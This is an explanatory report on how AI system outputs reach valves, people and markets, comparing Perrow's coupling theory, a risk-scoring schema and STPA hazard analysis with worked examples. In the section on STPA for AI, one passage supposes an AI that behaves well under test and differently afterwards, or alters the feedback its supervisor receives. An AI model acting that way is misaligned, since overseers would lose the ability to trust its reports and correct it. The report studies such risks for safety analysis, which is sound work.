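# How AI outputs reach machines, people and markets, and how those connections shape risk

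## What it means for an AI output to have a target

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes in data and produces an *output*, such as a number, a text, a command to a machine or a call to another program. An output has no effect outside the computer until something or someone responds to it, and the effect depends on who or what responds. Suppose a program gives 70 when the right answer is 50. The same error does nothing on a researcher's screen, but spoils a batch if the number sets a valve in a chemical plant. If the number is the size of an order on an exchange, the error moves a price, and other traders then act on the new price.

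The risk from an AI system lies partly in the system and partly in its connections, so assessing an output means asking what it can change, how fast, and who has checked it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) gives two contrasting examples. Most research AI needs no elaborate safeguards because it controls nothing important and only scientists see what it produces. Robotic welding equipment runs on fairly simple control software but still has several layers of protection, because a welding arm can injure the people who work beside it.

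### The parts of the chain

A household thermostat has all the parts in a simple form. A thermometer on the wall reads 17 degrees, the owner has chosen 20, and the thermostat sends an "on" signal, which is the output. The thermostat is the *controller*, meaning whatever issues commands to a process, whether software, an AI model or a person. A relay in the boiler receives the signal and opens the gas valve. Together, the relay and valve are the *actuator*, which turns an output into a change in the world. In other systems, a person may do this job. The heating of the room is the *controlled process*, the process the commands are meant to steer. When the room warms and the thermometer reads 20, the thermostat switches the boiler off. This is a *feedback loop*, because the output's effect becomes a later input to the same system. The *delay* is the time between an output and its effect on a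 given thing, which is seconds for the gas flame and perhaps half an hour for the room.

Industrial control loops have the same structure. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists sensors, a controller with set points, and actuators such as control valves, breakers, switches and motors. Disturbances in the process produce new sensor signals, and the cycle starts again.

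A *target* is anything whose state an output changes, directly or through other things, whether or not anyone aimed at it. The thermostat's targets include the relay, the flame, the water in the radiators, the air in the room and the gas bill. The air is a *downstream target* because the signal affects it only through the boiler. Suppose the thermostat hangs in a sunny hall and, on a bright winter day, keeps the boiler off while the pipes in a north-facing bathroom freeze. The pipes were always a target, and if nobody had counted them, they were an *overlooked target*. No reading would have revealed the damage, because the only thermometer was in the hall.

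*STPA Introduction*, a set of MIT teaching slides by John Thomas (2024), gives four conditions for controlling anything, taken from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out the state of the process, and a model of it. The thermostat in the hall meets all four conditions for the hall, but it fails the third for the bathroom because it can't measure the temperature there.

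Thomas applies the scheme to the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. During the descent its legs unfolded as planned, but the movement shook the sensors in the footpads, which sent the computer a momentary touchdown signal. The computer then shut down the descent engines, as its specification required, and the lander fell to the surface, hitting it at about 80 kilometres an hour. On Thomas's account no component failed, so inspecting each part separately would have found nothing wrong. The command to deploy the legs had a second target, the footpad sensors, whose reading returned to the computer as false evidence of a landing.

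An AI system can replace the controller without any change to the rest of the chain. A model trained on past temperatures and weather forecasts could use the same relay to run the same boiler and pipes. But nobody wrote the rule that turns the model's inputs into outputs, so an engineer cannot simply read the rule to find out when the model will send the signal.

Lawmakers have included the connection to the world in the definition of AI. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list this influence as the last of seven elements in the definition. The OECD's own definition uses the same phrase. A summary of the guidelines by the law firm Stevens & Bolton gives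 a robot arm as a physical example, and data flows and software ecosystems as virtual ones.

The guidelines also distinguish a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. A company's document assistant might have the objective of answering questions accurately and the intended purpose of helping one department with its work. Neither covers everything its answers may change, since an employee in another department could paste an answer into a contract.

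An output's target can be hard to identify even when its purpose is clear. Williams and Yampolskiy describe one output of an AI in a chemical plant in five ways: as a signal inside the computer, the controller's electrical output, the movement of a valve, the rate of flow through the valve, and a variable in the reaction downstream. All five descriptions are correct, but one target can be as intended while another is not. The valve can be in the position the software set while a half-blocked pipe delivers too little to the reactor, and the flow can be right while an impure feedstock makes the reaction too hot. Williams and Yampolskiy score each target separately because an analyst who uses one description may miss consequences that show up only under another.

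### Four routes from output to effect

Williams and Yampolskiy name three routes by which an AI output gains some control over the world. It can inform people who then make decisions, or it can drive actuators directly, as in a robot or a chemical plant. It can also act through information systems; their example is a social media bot that answers users in real time. *Agents*, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by calling software tools, also belong to this third route.

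The first two routes are often found in the same building. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, sorts uses of AI by their place in a plant. *Operational technology* means the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. Close to the machinery, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that balance loads or hold a process in a known safe state. One level up, models check for early signs of faulty equipment and alert an operator. Higher up, they predict when machines will need maintenance. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are mostly used in the business networks at the top, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

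The route from output to effect depends more on how the system is connected than on the model. A program that detects an abnormal pressure can light a lamp or close a valve, and its calculation is the same in both cases. With the lamp, a person stands between the output and its effect, and how much protection that gives depends on what the person does. An operator who closes the valve whenever the lamp comes on is only an actuator, while one who checks a second gauge first is also acting as a controller.

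Williams and Yampolskiy warn that outputs that travel through information systems can cause harm even though they move nothing physical. An AI confined to social media can damage reputations and the quality of information, and a mail filter can throw away a message that somebody needed.

This report adds trading and pricing to Williams and Yampolskiy's list as a fourth route. They deserve separate treatment from information systems, even though an order reaches an exchange as data, because their target is a price that many other parties read and act on, often with software of their own. Those parties' reactions change the next price the first system reads, so the feedback loop passes through competitors whom no single operator controls. Williams and Yampolskiy mention stock trading only to illustrate speed. They observe that on an assembly line at least a few seconds pass between stages,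 and an operator can see that something has gone wrong and step in. In real-time trading, a person has neither the time nor the view of the system to do so reliably.

### Coupling and complexity

The assembly line and the market differ in *coupling*, the connection by which a change in one component changes another. Coupling is tight when effects follow fast and with little slack, and loose when there is time and room to absorb them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow judged how prone a system is to accidents by how tightly it is coupled and whether its parts interact in a linear or a complex way.

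Perrow's later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, describes how tightly coupled systems differ from loosely coupled ones, and linear systems from complex ones. In a tightly coupled system, processing cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers are those the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, staff can delay or reorder the work and improvise substitutes. Linear systems keep their parts separate and give operators direct information about them. Complex systems pack parts closely together, share components between functions and contain many feedback loops, and operators must infer the state of the process from indirect signs. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has a complex interaction, because trouble in the first stage can surface in the second, where operators are not looking for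 it.

AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site of the US health department, distinguishes the two properties in its summary of the book. A system is complex if no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action, and tightly coupled if a process, once started, must finish within a certain time. Many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals among them are also tightly coupled.

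Perrow drew the two dimensions as a chart with four corners:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers understand what is happening, but they cannot isolate the failure, and it brings down other parts. Breakdowns at different points on an assembly line do not combine in surprising ways. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it survives them because a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. Failures in a nuclear plant can interact unexpectedly, as in a university, and spread too quickly to isolate, as in a dam.

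Perrow argues that accidents in this last corner are unavoidable, starting from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings all fail now and then, so engineers add alarms, buffers and backups. In a complex system, two or more small failures will occasionally interact in a way that no designer foresaw, get past those safeguards and baffle the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures spread before anyone understands what is happening. Such accidents may be very rare, but Perrow called them "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if everyone does their job.

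Three Mile Island is his model case. Four failures coincided, any one of which the staff would have handled easily. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted. A newcomer who arrived about two hours in saw what the others had missed.

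In Perrow's view, adding safeguards does not obviously help, since each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Better management is not an easy solution either. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but a complex system needs local control, because only the people nearest the equipment can make sense of small, odd failures. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to do both.

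Critics have objected to the word "inevitable". A short commentary, RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, makes the logical point that complexity and coupling are standing conditions, and a condition needs some event to set an accident off. The engineering objection has more weight. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two dimensions and reject his pessimism, because the only remedy he considers is redundancy, the addition of backup parts. They grant that backups can misfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant. But designers can also remove hazards, simplify a system or loosen its coupling, and none of these need add complexity. (High-reliability theory, a rival school, answers Perrow from the side of organisation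 and training.)

The two positions are closer than they look. In his encyclopedia article, Perrow's remedies include redesigning systems to be simpler and more loosely coupled, as well as scaling back or abandoning dangerous ones. He notes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes were feasible. He also limits the scope of his theory. He judged Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle and the Exxon Valdez to be avoidable accidents in which people made large mistakes. The computer failures at the start of 2000 stayed isolated, which suggested to him that the world as a whole was less tightly coupled than many had thought. This leaves a claim about single, hard-wired systems, which is useful for AI because it helps identify where to look for risk.

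AI tends to push a system towards the complex side of the chart, and CISA and its partners warn that adding it to a plant usually makes the whole system more complex. Adaptive controllers, which re-estimate their model of a process as they run, are an early example. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a fault called bursting, which appeared as these controllers spread in the 1970s and 1980s and which a plain thermostat cannot have. While the process is steady, its signals carry too little information to estimate the model accurately, and the estimates drift until the system starts to oscillate. The oscillation produces more informative signals, so the estimates recover and the system settles again. An operator who does not know about bursting has no idea what happened. Designers could not predict the fault because it appeared only when the controller was running the real plant.

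Unlike complexity, coupling can differ between targets of the same output. A command that opens a valve changes the flow within a second, the temperature of a large tank over an hour, and the stock of finished product by the end of the week. An operator who has plenty of time to correct a mistake before it affects the stock may have none before it affects the flow.

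## How to find everything an output can affect

An engineer who knows a plant can list from memory how a valve affects flow, temperature and stock, but memory is less useful for finding targets nobody has thought of. Safety analysts therefore follow written procedures that make them check places they would otherwise skip. Two of these procedures suit AI systems. With Williams and Yampolskiy's scoring schema, the analyst starts at the output and works outwards, grading each target along the way. With System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use on aircraft, power plants and other safety-critical systems, the analyst starts from the harm and works back to the commands that could cause it.

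An invented example can show both. An AI controller sets a valve that lets cooling water into a jacket around a chemical reactor. The reaction gives off heat and speeds up as it gets hotter, so if too little water flows, the temperature rises faster and faster.

### Grading each target

Williams and Yampolskiy advise choosing targets at widely different scales, as in the five descriptions of their chemical-plant output. Scoring each target begins with the maximum damage, in money, injuries or any other harm. They estimate this by imagining that a human adversary seizes the AI component and does as much harm as possible through that one target. They don't use the true worst case because it would be unimaginably unlikely or would take a superhuman AI to bring about. Only 8 of the 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures they reviewed involved any malicious intent. They treat the estimate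 as an upper limit and expect an accident nearly always to do much less harm than an attack through the same target.

The estimate of maximum damage depends on how many safeguards the analyst assumes will fail when a component develops a fault. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a component that controls cooling at a nuclear plant. One analyst assumes the backup cooling works and puts the maximum damage at a day's lost production. Another assumes that the backup fails but the containment building holds, and counts the loss of the core. A third assumes that the containment fails too, and arrives at harm to millions of people. Williams and Yampolskiy do not settle how many failures to assume, and treat the figure as a rough measure of how much power the AI has over its surroundings.

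Next comes the risk of a system accident, another name for Perrow's normal accident. The analyst grades coupling and interaction and reads the result from a table, which is Perrow's chart with a middle row and column added:

| Coupling | Linear interaction | Moderate interaction | Complex interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | High |
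| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium |

The categories are deliberately coarse, because finer ones would probably be arbitrary. A more serious problem is that Williams and Yampolskiy describe the grade in one place as the risk of an accident and in another as its severity. These can differ widely, since a system may break down often without hurting anyone. "Catastrophic" describes severity, while Perrow's argument about coupling and complexity mainly concerns how accidents happen. The grade is more useful as a warning that a target needs closer study than as a measure of accident risk or severity.

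Another table covers damage to other people. One axis is the amount of energy available to the system or produced by it. Household appliances and computers count as low, transport and small factories as medium, and nuclear power and some chemical plants as high. The other axis is the knowledge gap, meaning how far the use of a technology has outpaced people's understanding of it.

| Energy | Low knowledge gap | Medium knowledge gap | High knowledge gap |
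|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | H3 | H3 | C4 |
| **Medium** | M3 | M3 | H4 |
| **Low** | L2 | L2 | M4 |

The letter shows how severe the damage is (low, medium, high or catastrophic), and the number shows how far the victims are from the system. Operators are first parties, other staff and users are second parties, unconnected bystanders are third parties, and future generations are fourth parties. Williams and Yampolskiy adapted both tables from a 2009 article on organisational accidents by Samir Shrivastava and colleagues, which was not about AI.

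Here are illustrative scores for the cooling valve at three scales, on the assumption that the plant and its controller are well understood:

| Target | Maximum damage | Coupling and interaction | Accident risk | Energy | Damage to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the valve | A broken valve | Medium, linear | Low | Low | L2 |
| Temperature of the reactor | A lost batch and a ruined vessel | High, moderate | High | Medium | M3 |
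| The site and its neighbours | Deaths inside and outside the fence | High, complex | Catastrophic | High | H3 |

The scale matters because Williams and Yampolskiy base safety measures on the grades. If the accident risk is medium or higher, they recommend simplifying the system around the AI and adding central control. They require an ethics committee if third or fourth parties could suffer significant damage. If the target has high damage potential, they require human oversight and conventional safeguards that contain no AI. An analyst who looked only at the valve's movement would not recommend any of these measures.

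The knowledge gap is harder to grade. Valves and reactors are mature technology, but a controller that learned its behaviour from data may be new to this use. The columns for a low and a medium gap are identical, so the result changes only if the gap is high. In that case, the site moves from H3 to C4, and the valve's movement goes from L2 to M4, which would mean that a broken valve does moderate damage to future generations. That makes no sense, and it shows that the table works poorly for small targets in new systems.

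### A robot vacuum and a chatbot

Williams and Yampolskiy tried the schema on three cases of their own, including a household robot vacuum. They treated the software that maps the house and steers the robot as its AI component. They listed two targets, the robot's movement through the home and the cleanliness of the floor. An adversary who controlled the steering might knock over furniture or drive the robot downstairs or into water, so they put the maximum damage at a few hundred dollars per robot, entered as $200 in their summary. They entered no amount for a dirty floor. They rated both targets L2, which means low damage to users and staff.

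They then had to add a footnote about a similar robot that had become entangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who was in pain until paramedics freed her. Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that this was more harm than they had thought such a robot could do.

Williams and Yampolskiy left out the sleeping woman because they considered only the steering software, and steering into a sleeping person does little harm by itself. The harm came from the cleaning mechanism, which was running when the robot reached her head. She was a downstream target, exposed only because the robot's steering and cleaning mechanism were working together. Their case study does mention that the robot could kill a very small pet or swallow a small valuable item, but neither possibility changed the damage estimate. The newspaper article they cite for the accident dates from 2015, six years before their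 paper, so a search of past accidents would have found a target that their thought experiment missed.

The second case was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 for light conversation and that users manipulated into producing hate speech. Williams and Yampolskiy gave it a single target, the creation of tweets, with a maximum damage of lost reputation. They rated both coupling and complexity as high because social networks are dense and unpredictable, which made the accident risk catastrophic. They rated the energy as low because tweets have no physical effect beyond sending data, and the knowledge gap as medium because a few companies had already run large chatbots. This put damage to others at L2, the same grade as the vacuum. Yet in their recommendations they call Tay's damage potential high.

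The recommendations fit the Tay incident better than its L2 grade does. L2 limits the victims to staff and users, but hate speech can also insult people who have no account. Williams and Yampolskiy say Microsoft should have consulted an ethics board, but this advice follows from Tay's score of 2 out of 3 on a separate scale for autonomy, not from the L2 grade. A simpler program that posted the same words would not have required an ethics board.

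A longer list of targets would also have helped. Tay's tweets affected the people they insulted, the users who read them and Microsoft's reputation. Because Tay picked up speech patterns from its users, their replies could affect what it wrote next. The list includes lost reputation as the only damage, which makes Microsoft look like the only victim.

Adding more targets would not fix the problem with using energy as a measure. The energy stored in a reactor vessel roughly limits how much an accident can destroy, but the energy used to send a message or place a trade doesn't limit its effects. A message uses almost no energy whether it persuades one reader or a million, and an order for ten shares takes about as many bytes as an order for ten million. Since computers count as low-energy, a system that only moves information can score at most M4, and only if the knowledge gap is high. A well-understood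 trading program would score L2, although Williams and Yampolskiy themselves warn that automated trading moves too fast for people to intervene reliably.

Energy therefore cannot measure harm to people's minds, to audiences or to markets, but the estimate of maximum damage can, because it may include any kind of harm. Williams and Yampolskiy's remaining case is HAL 9000, the fictional ship's computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and they put the damage that HAL could do just by talking to the crew at $5 billion. For a feed or a trading system, an analyst would do better to use the maximum damage estimate without the energy table. The number of people an output reaches, or the money it can commit, might replace energy on the scale, but Williams and Yampolskiy offer no thresholds for either.

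A wider problem is that Williams and Yampolskiy have not validated their framework. Their examples are a vacuum cleaner, the film character HAL and a chatbot whose failure was already public. These are not enough to test the framework, and they call for others to apply it to real systems and learn where it helps. They did not check whether targets with higher grades have more accidents or worse ones, or whether two analysts would give the same target the same grade. HAL's scores suggest that grades can change a lot depending on what the analyst knows. Williams and Yampolskiy rate HAL's potential to escape control at 2 out of 3 when they use their knowledge of the plot, but at 0 when they use only what people believed before the mission, because the engineers had called HAL perfectly safe. An analyst can reasonably use the grades to decide which targets to study first, but they are not probabilities,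 and an M3 in one factory may not mean the same as an M3 in another.

### Working back from the loss

STPA does without grades. The standard guide is a handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018), who divide the work into four steps.

In the first step, stakeholders name the losses they will not accept. These can include deaths, damaged machines, leaks of private data and ruined reputations, so harm from text counts in the analysis just as harm from an explosion does. The analyst then names the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the cooled reactor, one hazard is that its temperature rises above the safe limit. A stuck valve is one cause of that hazard, not a hazard itself, and an analyst who starts from one cause easily overlooks the others. Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. The analyst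 then restates each hazard as a constraint, such as "the temperature must stay below the limit."

The second step is to draw who controls what. The operator is at the top, sets the target temperature and can take over by hand. Below the operator is the AI controller, which sends commands to the valve, and at the bottom is the reactor. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. Every controller also has a *process model*, its working picture of the process, which includes details such as whether the valve is open. The drawing shows information and authority rather than pipes, and it doesn't assume that commands are obeyed. The analyst sometimes finds flaws at this stage, such as an AI controller that commands the valve but receives no reading of its position.

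In the third step, the analyst goes through each command and looks for situations that would make it dangerous. Leveson and Thomas give four kinds of *unsafe control action*. Applied to the command "open the cooling valve", they produce entries like these:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the cooling valve |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The valve stays shut while the reactor heats up |
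| The controller gives it when it is harmful | Water chills the reactor at the start, so unreacted chemicals build up and later react all at once |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The valve opens after the reaction has begun to make more heat than the jacket can remove |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The valve closes after a brief dip in the reading, while the reaction is still making heat |

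Each entry includes the circumstances, because they determine whether an action such as opening a valve is safe. Engineers would not have put a command in the design if it were dangerous in every situation. Leveson and Thomas regard the four kinds as complete, and they treat an excessive amount or a wrong direction as subdivisions. They also forbid the analyst to remove an entry because a safeguard exists, since in the worst case the safeguard fails. That rule would have ended the argument over the nuclear plant's cooling, where each analyst stopped at a different safeguard.

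An analyst using Williams and Yampolskiy's schema would have no reason to write down the third entry in the table. The command is correct and the valve opens fully, but the command comes a few minutes too late to prevent the accident. The schema's estimate of maximum damage covers this outcome, because an adversary who holds the valve shut does at least as much damage, but it doesn't lead anyone to ask how an honest controller might come to act late. The schema does record the delay between an output and its effect, as one of four indicators of whether people can intervene in time, but here the effect is immediate and the output itself is late.

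The fourth step is to work out how each entry could happen. The controller might be slow because its computer is busy or because software delays the temperature signal by smoothing it. Its process model might be wrong. If the controller has no reading of the valve's position, its model may record the command it sent a minute ago as carried out even if the valve didn't move, so the controller doesn't send another. A controller trained on last year's recipe may predict a gentler reaction than the one now in the vessel. Leveson and Thomas give a similar example from aircraft braking. While the anti-skid system is working, the wheels can briefly register zero speed, and a controller that accepts this reading without checking it treats the aircraft as stopped and leaves the brakes off.

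Some losses occur even when the controller gives a correct command on time, because something further along fails to carry it out or carries it out differently. The cooling valve may jam, or a second controller may override the first. In one of the handbook's examples, a navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Few people, if any, knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood in the dummy's path, so the software did what its designers had intended and fired a live missile from a better position.

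STPA can miss effects too. Leveson and Thomas note that the control drawing usually leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire might spread. Suppose the cooling jacket bursts and sprays an electrical cabinet beside the reactor. The cabinet is a downstream target of the valve, but it is not in the drawing because no command or feedback passes between them. An analyst who uses Williams and Yampolskiy's method to trace effects from the valve to the water to the surroundings is more likely to notice it. For a system with several controllers, an analyst with time for only one method should probably choose STPA, then trace the physical route from the actuator.

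Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the causes that the others did and many more, at lower cost. In some comparisons, there had been a real accident that the analysts weren't told about, and only those using STPA found its cause. Such blind tests are good evidence, much better than any for the scoring schema. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method themselves, and the handbook doesn't describe any of the comparisons in detail, referring readers to workshop presentations for some of them. The results also come mostly from conventional engineering, so it is unclear how well STPA works when part of the system is an AI model.

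### STPA on systems that contain AI

*Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) gives the fullest set of counts. It analyses a language-processing tool at the Aerospace Corporation, where managers write weekly reports about their customers. One model picks out the negative passages, and another compares them across customers. Passages with a similarity score of 65% or more go to a person, who decides whether several customers share a risk.

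Crombie and Byrne drew 13 control structures and derived 69 loss scenarios from unsafe control actions. They found another 86 in which the controller's command was sound but an actuator did not carry it out properly, or the controlled process itself went wrong. They proposed more than 100 mitigations based on all these scenarios. The first hazard on their list is that managers may not write down bad news, which concerns neither model. A model that reads every report perfectly will still miss a risk that nobody reported, and no test of the model would reveal this hazard. They list clearer guidance to managers as the remedy.

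The counts deserve caution. The categories printed under the 69 scenarios add up to 83, so some scenarios may appear twice. Also, 39 of the scenarios come from writing three for every control structure, so an analyst who drew twice as many structures would have reported twice as many of these scenarios. The figures show that the method produces a long list, but Crombie and Byrne do not report how many of the listed failures later happened, or whether the tool failed in a way that the list had missed.

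*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines three systems chosen to differ as much as possible. The first is a simple statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns clinicians of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. The second is a reinforcement-learning system, one that improves by trial and reward, which a Canadian team is building to set insulin doses for people with diabetes without a person approving each dose. In the third case, artists who draw storyboards for video use text-to-image generators. The lead author drew three boundaries for each system and one control diagram for each boundary, making nine diagrams in all.

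The analysis of the three systems started from 14 losses. Only two are death or injury. Seven concern performance, including lost time, money and reputation, and the other five include losses of patients' privacy, a diabetic's comfort and autonomy, and the diversity of artists' images. An analyst who graded these systems by energy would have missed the twelve losses that are not death or injury.

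The sepsis alert shows what an analyst gains by including the people who use a model. One hazard is that a clinician misdiagnoses a baby. Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, yet the baby could still be harmed because a clinician trusted an imperfect alert too much or misread it. The alert's role also depends on hospital policy. It is feedback if clinicians may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alert becomes the controller and the clinician is closer to an actuator, like the operator who closes a valve whenever a lamp comes on.

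STPA needed some changes for this work. Rismani and colleagues could apply the four kinds of unsafe control action with little change, but what counted as "too late" often depended on how people used the system as well as on technical timing. They also added a type of loss scenario that they consider specific to AI, in which a developer retrains or updates a model, or people find new uses for it, but the safeguards still fit the earlier version. Another common cause was a missing communication channel between teams. Developers often build a model on data that another group collected years before, and the people who know the data's faults never learn how those faults affect the model. As a check, the lead author compared the hazards with published research and consulted experts. The exercise is good evidence that analysts can apply STPA to AI, but it does not show that they would find more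 than they would with another method.

In the cooling-valve example, the AI gives the commands. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) covers the reverse case, where a person supervises a process that contains an AI. It examines each part of the control loop for reasons the person might lose control, and describes 16 scenarios: five in the supervisor's decisions, six in the supervisor's picture of the AI, four in the supervised process, and one in the links between them.

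Several of these scenarios have no counterpart in a chemical plant, because a reactor cannot tell that it is being supervised. An AI with some knowledge of its situation might behave well during tests and differently afterwards, or it might alter the feedback its supervisor receives. Other scenarios come from human decisions. A company may see that it should switch a system off but keep it running because the business depends on it, or a government may relax a rule because no accident has happened yet. The list is useful for prompting questions, but it mixes failures that organisations have long experience of with others that rest on theory, and Barrett and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of them are.

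They acknowledge that their table covers only one simple kind of control loop during operation, and leaves out design and training, groups of interacting AI systems, and AI controllers like the one that sets the valve. They did not compare STPA with any rival, and they say that no known method of hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. Their only worked example is hypothetical. They found the table easy to apply to it, but this is weak evidence because they wrote the table themselves.

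### Where to draw the boundary

Both methods depend on first deciding what to include in the analysis, before any scoring or drawing. Car ferries on the coast of Washington state once came to a standstill because drivers could not move their rental cars off the boats. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled all the company's cars on board, and the service had to wait for tow trucks. In Leveson and Thomas's account, no component of the cars failed. The ferry service was an overlooked target, and an analyst who considered only the car, its driver and a possible thief would have had no reason to consider ferries.

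Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advise putting inside its boundary whatever the designers have some control over. For a nuclear plant, that includes the release of radioactive material but not the wind or the nearby city, and the analyst assumes that the wind blows towards the city. This keeps the work practical, because the designers can do something about every hazard on the list. But things outside the boundary count only if the analyst thinks to include them among the losses or the worst-case conditions. The rental company controlled its device but not the ferries, so this advice alone would not have led it to consider them.

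In the scoring schema, the same decision is where to draw the line between the AI and the rest of the system. Williams and Yampolskiy quote Perrow's remark that people could argue interminably over the line between a part, a unit and a subsystem, and they advise repeating the analysis with the line in different places. In their vacuum example, a line around the whole robot would have enclosed the cleaning mechanism, and a line around the whole room would have required them to consider who might be lying on the floor.

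Rismani and colleagues drew the boundaries of AI systems around activities in which somebody makes decisions, such as collecting data, building the model or using it. They found the model itself, though the obvious place for a boundary, a poor choice because developers have little view of what it learns and little direct control over it, even though they decide what data to collect and how to design and test the model. They stress that they used three boundaries per system for convenience and that another analyst might need more.

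Setting a boundary for a general-purpose system is even harder. For the image generator, Rismani and colleagues rejected "use of the demo" because it was too vague for anyone to say whether a hazard within it was controllable. They narrowed the boundary to making and publishing one particular kind of output, such as a storyboard. At that scale, someone has control through the prompt, the safety filters and the decision to publish. But an analysis of storyboards covers only storyboards, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every use in advance. Rismani and colleagues reply that separate boundaries share commands and feedback, so an analyst can still follow a hazard from one to the next. However, the analyst can follow only the links that someone has drawn, and an overlooked target usually has none.

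The result depends on who does the analysis, because analysts simplify, make choices about values, and decide whether to include social causes. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds study the same system and compare their lists. In their own cases, one author did each analysis and the others reviewed it. Until someone compares independent lists for the same AI system, nobody can say how much a typical list reflects the analyst rather than the system.

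Outsiders can supply some of the knowledge the analyst lacks. Rismani and colleagues recommend drawing on regulations, published catalogues of harm and research with affected communities when naming losses, before anyone sets a boundary. A ferry operator could have told the rental company what happens to a parked car at sea, and a person who sleeps on the floor could have named the target missing from the robot vacuum analysis.

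## When the output moves a valve, a motor or a vehicle

An AI system can affect a valve by suggesting a setting to an operator, by passing a target to an ordinary controller, or by positioning the valve itself. These three degrees of control differ mainly in what could still catch a mistake. Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese maker of industrial control systems, describes them in its account of a test at a chemical plant.

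A *setpoint* is the target that an ordinary controller is designed to hold, like the 20 degrees on a thermostat. In most plants that controller is a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller, which calculates each correction from the present error, its build-up over time and how fast it is changing. Some plants add advanced process control, software that uses a mathematical model of the process to update the setpoints as conditions change.

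| Degree of control | What the AI emits | What can still catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A suggested setting | The operator, and everything below |
| Setpoint | A target for a conventional controller | Limits on which setpoints the controller accepts, and everything below |
| Direct command | The position of a valve or the speed of a motor | Limits on commands, and interlocks |

An *interlock* is a safeguard, separate from the controller, that blocks or stops a dangerous action. Suppose a model wrongly calculates that a vessel should run at 95 degrees instead of 85. An operator who knows the vessel may ignore the advice. A PID controller that receives 95 as a setpoint will heat the vessel smoothly and accurately to 95, unless somebody has configured it to reject setpoints above 90. If the model controls the steam valve directly, it can also move the valve badly, for example by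 opening and shutting it every few seconds. A conventional controller would have prevented that movement.

### A distillation column in Japan

The best-documented case of direct control is a single distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi owned by ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker that was part of JSR until April 2022. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of the rubber, by heating a mixture so that the substance with the lower boiling point evaporates first. The two substances in this column are hard to separate cleanly because they boil at similar temperatures.

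The plant was already highly automated, but operators still controlled this column themselves, adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with support from Yokogawa. They wanted to keep the liquid level in the column steady and use as much waste heat as possible, so that the plant would burn less fuel to make steam. These aims conflict because extra heat boils off liquid and changes the level. Rain or snow could also upset the balance by suddenly cooling the outside air. PID control doesn't work well when there are several disturbances at once, so people had to judge each adjustment.

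Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed a reinforcement-learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, or FKDPP. It learned to run the column on a simulator that engineers built from the plant's design information. According to Yokogawa material in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, training took about 30 trials. The plant's existing control system monitors pressures, flows and temperatures. The trained model gets its readings from that system and sends valve settings back through it. Yokogawa's announcements do not list the sensors the model uses.

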